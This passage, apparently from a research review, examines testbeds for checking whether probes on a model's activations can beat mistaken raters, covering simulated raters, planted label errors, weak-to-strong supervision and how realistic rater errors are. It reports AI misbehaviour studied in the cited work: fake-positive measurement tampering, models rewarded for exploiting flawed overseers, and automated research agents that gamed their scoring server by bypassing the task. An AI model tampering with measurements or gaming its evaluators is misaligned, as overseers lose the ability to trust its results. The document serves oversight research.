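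An experimenter can also make a model less accurate by not letting it reason before it answers. Vals AI tested Nvidia's modified version of Llama 3.3, which scored 62.4% with reasoning and 47.7% without. A probe on the model's activations when it answers without reasoning might recover some of the answers it otherwise reaches only by reasoning. But reasoning may produce information that was not there before, in which case even a probe fitted to the gold labels would fail.

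Another option is to handicap the raters, as the QuALITY experiments did. For example, raters could read only the abstract of a scientific paper while the model reads all of it. They would then make mistakes however good the model is. But they would know they hadn't read the rest of the paper, whereas people who misunderstand a subject often don't realize it, so the two groups may make different mistakes. Handicapping the raters also doesn't make the model's stated answers worse, so an internal signal would still add little to them.

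The questions have to become harder to keep ahead of current models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) considers several ways to do this, but not all suit a testbed. Models still do badly on some visual tasks, such as matching furniture parts to the steps of an assembly manual, but people do these well, so the raters would know more than the model. Work that is hard to grade, such as a publishable article, has no reliable gold labels.

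Epoch AI's most promising suggestion is to use problems that no human expert can solve but whose solutions a program can check. For instance, nobody may know how to place a certain number of points on a grid with no three on a line, but a program can check any proposed arrangement in moments. The gold label then doesn't depend on experts, and the questions can be hard enough for the best models to fail. However, the raters would have to judge the arrangement without running the program, which is again a handicap. The program also can't confirm a claim that no arrangement exists, and most questions in law or medicine have no such program.

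Epoch AI notes that unsolved problems of this kind are hard to devise. Attempts at one problem may share mistakes, so 300 attempts at three problems are weaker evidence than answers to 300 separate questions. Optimisation tasks, which Epoch AI also recommends, may be easier to find in large numbers. If the task is to speed up a numerical program, raters can read two versions and judge which is faster, and the experimenter can time both to get the gold label.

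## Simulated raters and planted errors

Collecting mistakes from human raters is slow, and a small change to the design can mean collecting them all again. Many researchers therefore replace the human rater with a model or a rule. This lets them produce thousands of labels within hours, choose which items the rater gets wrong, and repeat an experiment with only one thing changed. They can also give the rater a single known weakness, which is impossible with a person.

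### Artificial sandwiching

While planning sandwiching experiments with people, Samuel Bowman considered a faster version, "artificial sandwiching", in which a weaker language model replaces the non-expert. For example, a small model could judge debates between two larger models about exam questions, or a model that can read only a short text at a time could question one that has read a long document.

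The main argument for simulating raters with a model is speed. An experiment with people usually takes weeks to set up, each question takes a person tens of minutes, and the researcher may have to revise the procedure many times before it works. With a model, the researcher can try each idea in a few hours and test only the promising ones with people.

The main difficulty with using a small model to supervise a large one is that the two may differ only in ability. If so, the small model's best strategy is to ask the large one for the answer and accept it, and researchers learn little about supervising a model that might mislead its supervisor. Researchers can create a conflict by telling the large model to defend wrong answers, but that suits only some methods of supervision, such as debate. These experiments also give researchers no practice working with people, or with the particular ways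 a model's aims might differ from a person's.

This difficulty matters less for testing an internal signal, because the rater and the model don't have to be in conflict. A rule or a smaller model can supply the wrong labels.

### Models that are wrong for Bob

Mallen and colleagues used rules. They built 12 datasets of yes/no questions, covering arithmetic, cities, books, science and short texts, and gave every item both a correct label and a label from a rule that makes systematic mistakes. In the addition dataset, the rule counts a statement as true if its result equals the correct sum with the first digit raised by one, and as false otherwise. The correct sum of 274 and 358 is 632, so the rule accepts only 732:

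| Statement | Correct label | Rule's label |
|---|---|---|
| 274 + 358 = 632 | true | false |
| 274 + 358 = 732 | false | true |
| 274 + 358 = 635 | false | false |

Mallen and colleagues made statements like the one in the last row by changing a random digit in either the correct sum or the rule's sum. Without such statements, the rule's label would always be the opposite of the truth.

Hardly anyone adds the way the arithmetic rule does, but some of the other rules resemble shortcuts that people take. One treats the largest city in a region as its capital, which is a mistake people do make. Another treats a review as favourable if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

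Mallen and colleagues then fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to give the correct label when the prompt contained the name Alice and the rule's label when it contained Bob. Bob represents the misled rater, and the model repeats his mistakes in its stated answer.

They fitted their probes only on prompts with Alice's name. The model normally answers these prompts correctly, so a probe that fits them could be tracking either the truth or what the model is about to say. On prompts with Bob's name, the truth and the model's answer differ.

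In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They counted the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard, measuring difficulty for addition by the size of the smaller number. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions, where the model is truthful, and need the probe for hard questions, where the model may not be truthful.

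They scored the probes by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's labels on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to correct labels on Alice's prompts. Both AUROCs measure agreement with the truth. A PGR of 0 means the probe is no better than one that learned Bob's mistakes, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as one that learned from correct labels in truthful contexts.

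The best method used each prompt twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false" (or the equivalent answers), and fitted a linear classifier to both sets of activations together. It recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and ceiling AUROC when only the name changed, and 75% when the questions also became harder. In the harder test, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

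PGR is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. For the dataset about capitals they were 0.89 and 0.93, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would have a PGR of −1. Mallen and colleagues explain that the models had trouble learning the wrong labels for this dataset. Experimenters should therefore report the floor and ceiling alongside PGR, and check that the model learned the planted errors.

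On Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, but some on later layers followed Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, testing only on questions like those used to fit the probes. An experimenter can follow this rule without knowing the correct answer to any question the rater gets wrong.

They also tried to detect when a model was giving untruthful answers, without using any examples of such answers. They recorded the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how unusual the scores were on new questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Bob's unfamiliar name can't fully explain this result, because the detector did less well on the datasets where the model behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

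The name is still the most artificial part of the design. The model may need either the correct answer or the wrong rule, depending on the name, which encourages it to keep the two separate. In ordinary training data, nothing marks the labels that the rater got wrong. Training on Alice's prompts may also have strengthened the information that the probe was meant to detect. Mallen and colleagues suggest future tests with more natural supervision, in which the prompt doesn't reveal whether a label is reliable.

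### Several measurements fooled at once

Developers sometimes replace raters with automatic checks. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which several checks all indicate success even though the task has failed. It introduces four datasets in which each item has a correct label and the results of several checks.

One dataset turns the story of the diamond in the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. Code for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the list, and three measurements follow: the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest, and whether a printed description of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector's code puts a hard rock in the vault, fixes the shine reading at the diamond's value and replaces the printed description.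 The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is still there. Detection methods have to score real positives higher than fake ones, and Roger and colleagues measured this by AUROC. Taking a vote among the measurements doesn't help because all the measurements are positive in both cases.

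The methods can learn from two sets of programs. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set includes fake positives that are not marked as fake. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

Roger and colleagues deliberately kept fake positives out of the trusted set. People can rule out measurement tampering only when they understand what an AI system did. They might understand a system trained to imitate human demonstrations, for example, but no longer understand it once reinforcement learning has changed its behaviour. If they could reliably label tampering in the later behaviour, they would hardly need a detector. Including examples of tampering in the trusted set would therefore have made the test easier than the problem it represents.

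As a result, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are true of exactly the same trusted programs. A probe fitted to that set could learn either one, just as training can produce either a direct translator or a human simulator.

One method gets around this by using untrusted programs whose measurements disagree. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The method fits a probe to tell these programs from trusted ones, then uses it to look for similar signs of interference where all the measurements are positive. This works only if failed tampering resembles successful tampering.

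On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to matching a probe fitted to the correct labels. A second dataset contains GPT-4-written stories about an AI system that must meet a profit target and may try to deceive an auditor. The method based on disagreement did best on these stories but was far from perfect. A probe fitted to the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rate fake positives above real ones.

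The most realistic dataset consists of programs and their tests. One fake positive is a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead, which passes when the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method did much better than the simple baselines on this dataset. This may be due more to the models than the methods, since even training on the correct labels gave poor results. Roger and colleagues also point out that a failed attempt in this dataset leaves no strong evidence of tampering, which the disagreement method depends on.

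### A small model as the rater

A small model makes mistakes without being given a rule for making them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to supervise a larger one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new items. They then fine-tuned the larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

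Their version of PGR uses accuracy, with the small model's accuracy as the floor. If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

With models from the GPT-4 family, students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, but in predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Reward models perform this prediction task in RLHF, so this result is the most relevant one for anyone training on human ratings.

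Burns and colleagues improved results on language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this reward raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor on the rater-error subset, the items the supervisor got wrong. Ordinary students copied some of these mistakes, and the confidence reward reduced the copying. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. They suggest that large models may have difficulty learning smaller models' errors, at least from limited data. With unlimited data, a student trained only to match the supervisor's labels should eventually copy the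 supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of 0.

### The same error rate with different mistakes

An experiment in the appendix tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped as many as the small model had got wrong, so the error rate stayed the same. They chose the flipped items in several ways:

- at random
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
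- the questions on which the large model, trained on correct labels, was least confident
- the questions it had answered correctly with the most confidence.

The students' accuracy varied greatly even though the labels were always equally accurate. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students quickly learned to copy the mistakes. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the mistakes came from the small model, students often improved at first and then began to copy them.

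A simpler experiment by Burns and colleagues shows why. They fitted linear probes to a model's activations on science questions. The supervisor probes could use only some of the numbers in each activation. The student probes, trained on the supervisors' labels, could use all of them, so they could reproduce their supervisors exactly. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random ones, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

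In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added the small supervisor model's verdict to each prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect". The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The confidence reward raised it only to 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks.

Experimenters should report both the rater's error rate and how easily a model can predict the errors. One way to measure predictability is to train a model on the rater's labels and check how often it repeats the rater's errors on new items. If it rarely does, even an ordinary classifier may look resistant to rater error.

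### Deciding which weak labels to use

If some of a weak supervisor's labels are better than others, the student could learn from only the better ones. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very inaccurate. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small neural network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each label was correct, and kept the labels with the highest scores.

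On multiple-choice questions, the supervisor was right only about 53% of the time, but 98% of the labels the filter kept were correct. In another setting, a student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% before training and 81.2% after training on correct labels. It scored 80.9% after training on filtered labels, but only 75.1% after training on the labels in which the supervisor was most confident. The filter's advantage over confidence-based selection was smaller with other models. Filtered labels were significantly worse than correct ones in only two of eight combinations of supervisor and student.

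This filter detects a rater's mistakes from the rater's own activations. Human raters have no activations to read, so a filter like this could work well in a simulated testbed and be unusable with people. It also needs correct labels for a related set of questions. It still worked when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to new questions in the same format, but got worse when the format changed.

Someone with several weak supervisors also has to choose between them. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a supervisor's accuracy is not enough to decide this. Their student is a linear model that can reproduce some patterns in its labels and not others. In the simplest case,

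student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce,

where A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. The rest of the supervisor's error disappears in training. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the large errors follow a pattern that the student can learn.

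Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data, however plentiful, can't always identify the better supervisor. They construct two situations in which each supervisor gives the same labels, but the better supervisor in one is the worse in the other. Choosing correctly between them therefore requires some correct labels. Comparing supervisors reveals where they differ, but not the mistakes they share. The proofs cover linear students and squared error, so they don't apply directly to fine-tuning a large language model, but they are consistent with Burns and colleagues' experimental findings.

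### Automated research on weak supervision

Weak-to-strong experiments involve no people, so AI systems can run them by themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to raise PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days adapting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

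Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and to some extent on code (0.47). Their second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with its normal training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. It cautions that this was an early trial of a single method.

The agents could submit each idea to a server and receive its PGR, so they chose methods partly for how well those methods suited these particular models and tasks. Some agents also bypassed the intended task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer, ignoring the supervisor. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answers. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

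Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in their full account of the study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that automating this kind of research is already practical. The results support that conclusion when a computer can score each idea. But they also suggest that anyone using agents to search for better probes should keep some gold labels, and preferably whole tasks, where the agents cannot query them.

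### Overseers with programmed flaws

A small model's mistakes have no single known cause. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) studies a rater with specific, programmed flaws in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it has guessed.

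The rater, or overseer, is a program that predicts this score, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the prediction. A flawless overseer compares the clue with every word. A lazy one skips two of the good words, so it tends to score clues too low. A negligent one skips two of the bad words, and a biased one halves their similarity to the clue, so both tend to score clues too high.

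In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the model for clues that the flawed overseer scored higher than a flawless one would. These runs show how badly a flaw could mislead the overseer if the model were trying to exploit it.

| Overseer | True score | Overseer's score | True score with incentive | Overseer's score with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
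| Lazy | 3.06 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 1.46 | 3.94 |

Even without the incentive, the negligent and biased overseers overrated the trained model by about one and a half words. With the incentive, they overrated the model by more than two words. Their scores hardly changed, so someone who saw only those scores would barely have noticed that the clues had become much worse.

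The researchers then tried two ways of helping the overseer. In one, the model listed the good words that its clue was meant to suggest. This made up for laziness, because the overseer no longer had to search through the good words and only had to judge whether the guesser would pick all the listed ones. In the other, a second model also pointed out bad words that the guesser might pick first, which made up for negligence as well. Neither helped with bias, because a biased overseer misjudges a word's similarity even after a model points the word out.

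The flaws and remedies match so neatly because of how the researchers wrote the programs, as they acknowledge. A real person might also be lazy about checking the second model's objections. The experiment is more informative about training, whose results the programs did not determine in advance. With the second model's help, for instance, the incentive lowered the true score under a negligent overseer only from 2.95 to 2.87.

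The same design could test a probe. The experimenter would know each clue's true score, the overseer's score, and the reason for any difference. They could then check whether the probe detects clues that exploit negligence but misses those that exploit bias.

### From simulated raters to people

A failure with a simulated rater can reveal a weakness in a method. If a probe copies the mistakes of a rule that mislabels long questions, it may also copy a person's preference for long arguments. Success is harder to interpret because it may depend on the kind of mistake. An experimenter can check this by testing the probe with random errors, a small model's errors and errors that follow a simple rule, while keeping the questions, model and error rate the same. If the probe does well only with random errors, there is little point in testing it on people's mistakes.

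But these tests can't show which mistakes people make, how many people share them, or how people respond when a model argues with them. The tests may also be too easy, for two reasons given by Burns and colleagues. First, large models learn from human writing and probably represent human opinions well, whereas little in their training would lead them to represent the errors of one particular small model. A probe or student may therefore imitate people more easily than it imitates the small model. Second, the large models in these experiments were trained on text by people who could do the tasks correctly. On questions that mislead nearly everyone, much of the training text may contain the same mistake.

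Simulated raters are therefore most useful before a human study, when an experimenter can use them to compare many probes and choose the layer, the fitting method and the cut-off. Once those choices are fixed, a few hundred human mistakes are enough to test the best candidates fairly. Choosing the settings again after seeing the human results would make the probe look better than it is.

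## Whether the rater errors are realistic

Results from a simulated rater carry over to people only if both make similar mistakes. Because "realistic" is too vague to test, an experimenter can instead check simulated and human raters for the same specific properties.

| Property | How to measure it | What random flips would give |
|---|---|---|
| Errors depend on the item | How much labels vary between items of the same class | Only sampling noise |
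| Raters share mistakes | How often two raters err on the same items and choose the same wrong answer | No more overlap than chance |
| Raters are confident when wrong | Stated confidence on wrong and right labels | Nothing, since a flip has no confidence |
| Voting leaves the errors in place | The majority's error rate as raters are added | A rate that falls towards zero |
| Errors have known causes | The change in errors when time, knowledge, trust in a model or pay changes | No change |

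### Measuring dependence on the item and shared mistakes

Suppose raters call two pictures of dogs "cat" half the time overall. Perhaps everyone mislabels the first picture and nobody mislabels the second, or perhaps half the raters mislabel each. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, tell such cases apart with a measure they call noise transition heterogeneity:

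nth = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²

Here pᵢ is the distribution of labels for item i, and p̄ is the average distribution for items of the same true class. The measure is 0.5 if everyone mislabels one dog and 0 if the mistakes are spread evenly across the dogs. With few raters per item, chance alone makes the measure positive, so the experimenter should compare it with the value that random flips would give with the same number of raters.

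Rater errors can depend on the item and still be unrealistic. One common method flips labels based on projections of each item's features onto randomly drawn directions. As *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out, the resulting errors may not resemble those of human experts.

To find out whether two raters err on the same items, researchers use error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020):

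κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

p_obs is the share of items that both raters get right or both get wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if they erred independently. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time would match on 58% of items by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they match on 79%, κ is 0.5. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that, for equally accurate raters, κ is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce this overlap. If the raters' accuracies are very different, κ is low however similar their mistakes, so a simulated rater needs about the same error rate as people before the comparison means much.

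κ is more informative than a plain correlation between verdicts, such as the one Wen and colleagues reported for their two-test reward, because two accurate raters often agree even if they share no mistakes. But it ignores which wrong answer each rater gave. On multiple-choice questions, the experimenter should also report how often two raters who are both wrong choose the same option.

A simulated rater only needs to match people about as well as they match each other, which isn't perfectly. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests how people and vision models group visual elements. Among the ten people tested, pairwise κ averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

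### Effort, pay and attitudes to AI

The experiments on reading, programs and persuasion varied time, knowledge and trust. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested effort and pay in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. The researchers presented emissions figures from company reports as AI suggestions, and the workers checked them. Workers who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

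Workers' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted their performance better than demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation. A simulation with one "typical" rater would miss this variety.

### Human errors on known images

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, a dataset made by paying online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Three people labelled each image, for a base payment of $0.03 per ten images. The original labels served as the answer key.

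A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label was wrong on 9% of images. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the other nine classes, the majority label would have been wrong on about 6%. All three workers were right on 59.8% of images but gave the same label to 60.3%, so they gave the same wrong label to about 240 images. Independent, evenly spread errors would have produced about three such images.

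The workers shared some mistakes, but voting still removed half of the errors. A testbed of misled raters would have to select from the remaining 9%, some of which are three-way disagreements that Wei and colleagues settled at random.

They also tested whether the errors depended on the image or only on its class. They made synthetic labels with the same confusion rates between classes as the human labels. If people labeled a tenth of the trucks as cars, every truck had a one-in-ten chance of being labeled a car in the synthetic set. They then divided each class into five clusters of similar images. The human errors differed between clusters far more than the synthetic ones did (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

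This affects what a model learns. The table gives the accuracy of image classifiers on correctly labelled test images after training on the hardest version of the labels. This version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, which happened for 40% of images. The last column is the sum of Wei and colleagues' results for human labels and the differences they report.

| Training method | Human errors | Synthetic errors |
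|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CAL, a method for noisy labels | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Divide-Mix, another such method | 92.6% | 92.9% |

Wei and colleagues explain that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images, and that networks memorise those mistakes more easily than synthetic ones. An experimenter using the synthetic errors would also have preferred standard training to CAL, which was almost eight points better on human errors. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where standard training did only 1.2 points worse with human errors than with synthetic ones.

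Human errors are also harder to find from a trained model than random ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong labels using gradients, which show how each labelled example would change the model's weights. The tested models had already learned nearly all of their wrong labels. The method flagged 19.4% of examples when 20.3% of the labels were wrong at random, but only 11.8% when 16.5% were wrong because of human mistakes.

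The errors the gradient score missed were mostly on confusing images. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per image, it found 39% of the wrong labels on images that at least 90% of people got right, but only 11–18% on the others. A gradient score differs from a probe on activations, but the result suggests that a signal may look good on random errors and still miss errors that many people share.

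### Reproducing a cause of error

To create rater errors, Islam and colleagues add blur, frost or another distortion to an image, have four models label the distorted version, and attach one of those labels to the clean image. The experimenter therefore knows why each new error arose, especially if they keep only images that all four models labelled correctly before the distortion.

They compared their labels with the human labels in CIFAR-10H and with an existing dataset in which imperfect models had labelled clean images. When about 10% of labels were wrong in both their dataset and the existing one, light frost gave label distributions closer to the human ones than the existing dataset did (a distance of 0.133 against 0.180, where 0 means identical). When about 47% were wrong, low contrast was also closer (0.486 against 0.742). Light distortions matched people best overall, though partly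 because people seldom make mistakes on CIFAR-10H. Under severe distortions, many different images often got the same label, such as "frog" for heavy noise.

The same approach works for text. A simulated rater could imitate a person who ran out of time by reading only a few pages of a story, while the probed model reads all of it.

### Four kinds of wrong label in TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a dataset of 3,224 answers that language models gave to questions about supplied documents. Annotators marked whether the document supported each sentence, and the majority decided the final label. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, pairs who agreed would have been right at least 92%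 of the time, so the annotators made some of the same mistakes.

The dataset comes with four sets of noisy labels:

| Label set | How Chen and colleagues made it |
|---|---|
| Weak supervision | A language model judged whether the document supported each answer |
| Dissenting worker | They picked an annotator at random and used that person's labels wherever they differed from the final ones, adding more annotators until enough labels were wrong |
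| Dissenting label | They replaced randomly chosen final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed |
| Random flip | They flipped final labels at random |

They give the error rate as 15% in every set, although the language model's reported accuracy of 74.9% implies about 25% in the first.

The paper's introduction says that item-dependent errors, as opposed to random ones, significantly harm detectors of unsupported answers, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two kinds of error. A fine-tuned detector had an F1 score (which combines the share of bad answers it finds with the share of its alarms that are right) of 0.663 after training on clean labels and 0.631 to 0.643 on the four noisy sets. Random label flips gave the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which kind is worse.

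The dissenting labels are real human judgements, but other annotators outvoted each one. These sets therefore leave out the mistakes that most annotators shared, which are the most important ones for a testbed to include.

Chen and colleagues also show how unrealistic answers can make a task too easy. Their fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset of answers that a model had falsified on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two datasets of models' unprompted mistakes. The first dataset was also much larger, which may explain part of the difference.

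### Separating the item from the rater

A simulated rater can have the right error rate for the wrong reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a way to check this by splitting the error of rater i on item j in round t into three parts:

εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

βⱼ is the item's difficulty or ambiguity, which affects every rater. ρᵢ is the rater's stable tendency, due to expertise or carelessness, for example. σᵢⱼₜ covers passing lapses, such as those caused by fatigue. Adding raters averages out ρ and σ but leaves β in place.

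The paper applies this to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and they reviewed the labels and explanations two months later. A statistical model of the errors gave a standard deviation of 0.74 for items, 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for rounds, on a log-odds scale. An item one standard deviation harder than average therefore had about 2.1 times the odds of an error, and a rater one standard deviation worse than average had 1.35 times the odds. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error that other items had, but this figure is partly circular because the paper identified ambiguity from the annotations.

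In these results, any departure from the consensus counts as an error, so a mistake that everyone makes counts as correct. When the paper instead used each person's later view of their own labels as the standard, the spread between raters rose to 1.19 and the spread between items fell to 0.05. A testbed can use its gold labels as the standard, which makes shared mistakes visible.

To compare simulated raters with people, the experimenter would have both groups label the same items, some more than once, and fit the model to each group separately. Random flips would produce almost no spread between items or raters, while a fixed rule would produce a large spread between items and none between raters or rounds. If people differ from each other more than the simulated raters do, the experimenter can use several models or give each simulated rater its own bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates both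 personal biases and biases that several annotators share.

Similar spreads don't prove that both groups find the same items hard, so the experimenter also needs κ or an item-by-item comparison of error rates. The estimates become unreliable with few raters or repeats, and four raters is very few.

### Errors that survive training

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, even a testbed that perfectly copies people's current errors can understate the problem. Suppose a model makes 50 careless mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and raters accept 10% of the careless ones and 70% of the subtle ones, for a false positive rate of 40%. If training removes each mistake with the same probability that raters reject it, on average 5 careless and 35 subtle mistakes remain, and the false positive rate on those is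 62.5%. The raters are as good as before at catching each kind of mistake, but a testbed built before training would still give a rate of 40%.

The rise from 41% to 65% in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment fits this argument, but the faults in their training setup make it weak evidence about ordinary practice.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike those of people. In their example, a research agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers who are used to human mistakes might not look for this, and a testbed of human-written mistakes would not contain it. Copies of one model may also repeat a mistake across many answers, so 300 wrong answers could contain far fewer than 300 distinct mistakes.

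### What artificial errors are good for

The best defence of artificial errors is that they allow controlled comparisons. Burns and colleagues, for example, changed only which labels were wrong. By contrast, if the model is still learning from its raters, its knowledge and its mistakes change together, so a fall in a probe's accuracy could have several causes. Bowkis and colleagues themselves write that most of the research they propose needs tasks with a known ground truth. They suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and completed research that the model hasn't seen.

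The reply is convincing for questions about causes, such as whether a probe copies predictable errors more readily than random ones. It is less convincing for choosing between methods, since CIFAR-10N shows that synthetic errors can make the worse method look better. And we can't use a fixed set of errors to estimate how often raters will be fooled after further training.

### Fitting a simulated rater to people

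A small human study can show whether a simulated rater is good enough for the purpose:

1. **Run a pilot.** At least five people judge each of several hundred items with reliable gold labels, and some judge the same items again weeks later. They all see the same argument for each item, since randomly assigned answers can make the errors look random. The experimenter records their answers, confidence and time. Klein and colleagues' simulations suggest using many items, because even with 400 the 95% confidence interval for κ spans about 0.2.
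2. **Measure the properties.** The experimenter computes each measure for people and for random flips at the same error rate. Giving some raters more time or information shows whether the supposed cause matters.
3. **Fit the simulated rater on half of the items.** It is best to adjust the cause first, such as how much of a story the rater reads or how readily it accepts a model's answer. A language model is a reasonable starting point. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeats the labelling from 14 political science papers, found that recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and had trouble with the same texts. But those were mostly borderline texts, so the result doesn't show that models fall for the same persuasive falsehoods as people.
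4. **Recheck on new items.** The experimenter first compares the simulated rater with people on the other half of the pilot. If it matches them only on the items used for fitting, it has learned those items and not the cause of the errors. If the experiment includes training, people should also judge a sample of the trained model's new answers, because the simulated rater may no longer make the same mistakes as people on those.

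## Gold labels that share the raters' mistakes

Whoever produces the gold labels can be wrong about the same questions as the raters. These shared mistakes do more damage than the same number of random ones, because they occur on the questions where a good signal would be more accurate than the raters.

### What 60 wrong gold labels do to the example

In the example of 1,000 yes/no questions, the raters were right on 700 and Signal A on 800, including 240 of the 300 questions the raters got wrong. Suppose the gold label repeats 60 of the raters' 300 mistakes, and A is right on 48 of those 60. The raters now get credit for 60 wrong answers and score 76.0%. Signal A loses credit for 48 correct answers and gains it for 12 wrong ones, so it scores 76.4% and its lead over the raters falls from ten points to 0.4.

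Signal B, which repeated 200 of the raters' mistakes, benefits from the same change. If B is right on 20 of the 60 questions, its score rises to 82.0% and it looks clearly better than A.

| Gold labels | Raters | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 70.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 60 wrong, repeating the raters' mistakes | 76.0% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| 60 wrong at random | 67.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% |

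With random mistakes in the gold labels, A would still lead the raters by 8.8 points.

Reporting accuracy on the rater-error subset gives some protection. The subset shrinks from 300 questions to 240, but A still gets 80% right and B still gets 33%. This works only because the 60 lost questions were typical of the raters' mistakes. In practice, the questions that the answer key's writers also get wrong are probably the most misleading, and a signal may be most useful on those questions.

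### A document collection whose errors models learned

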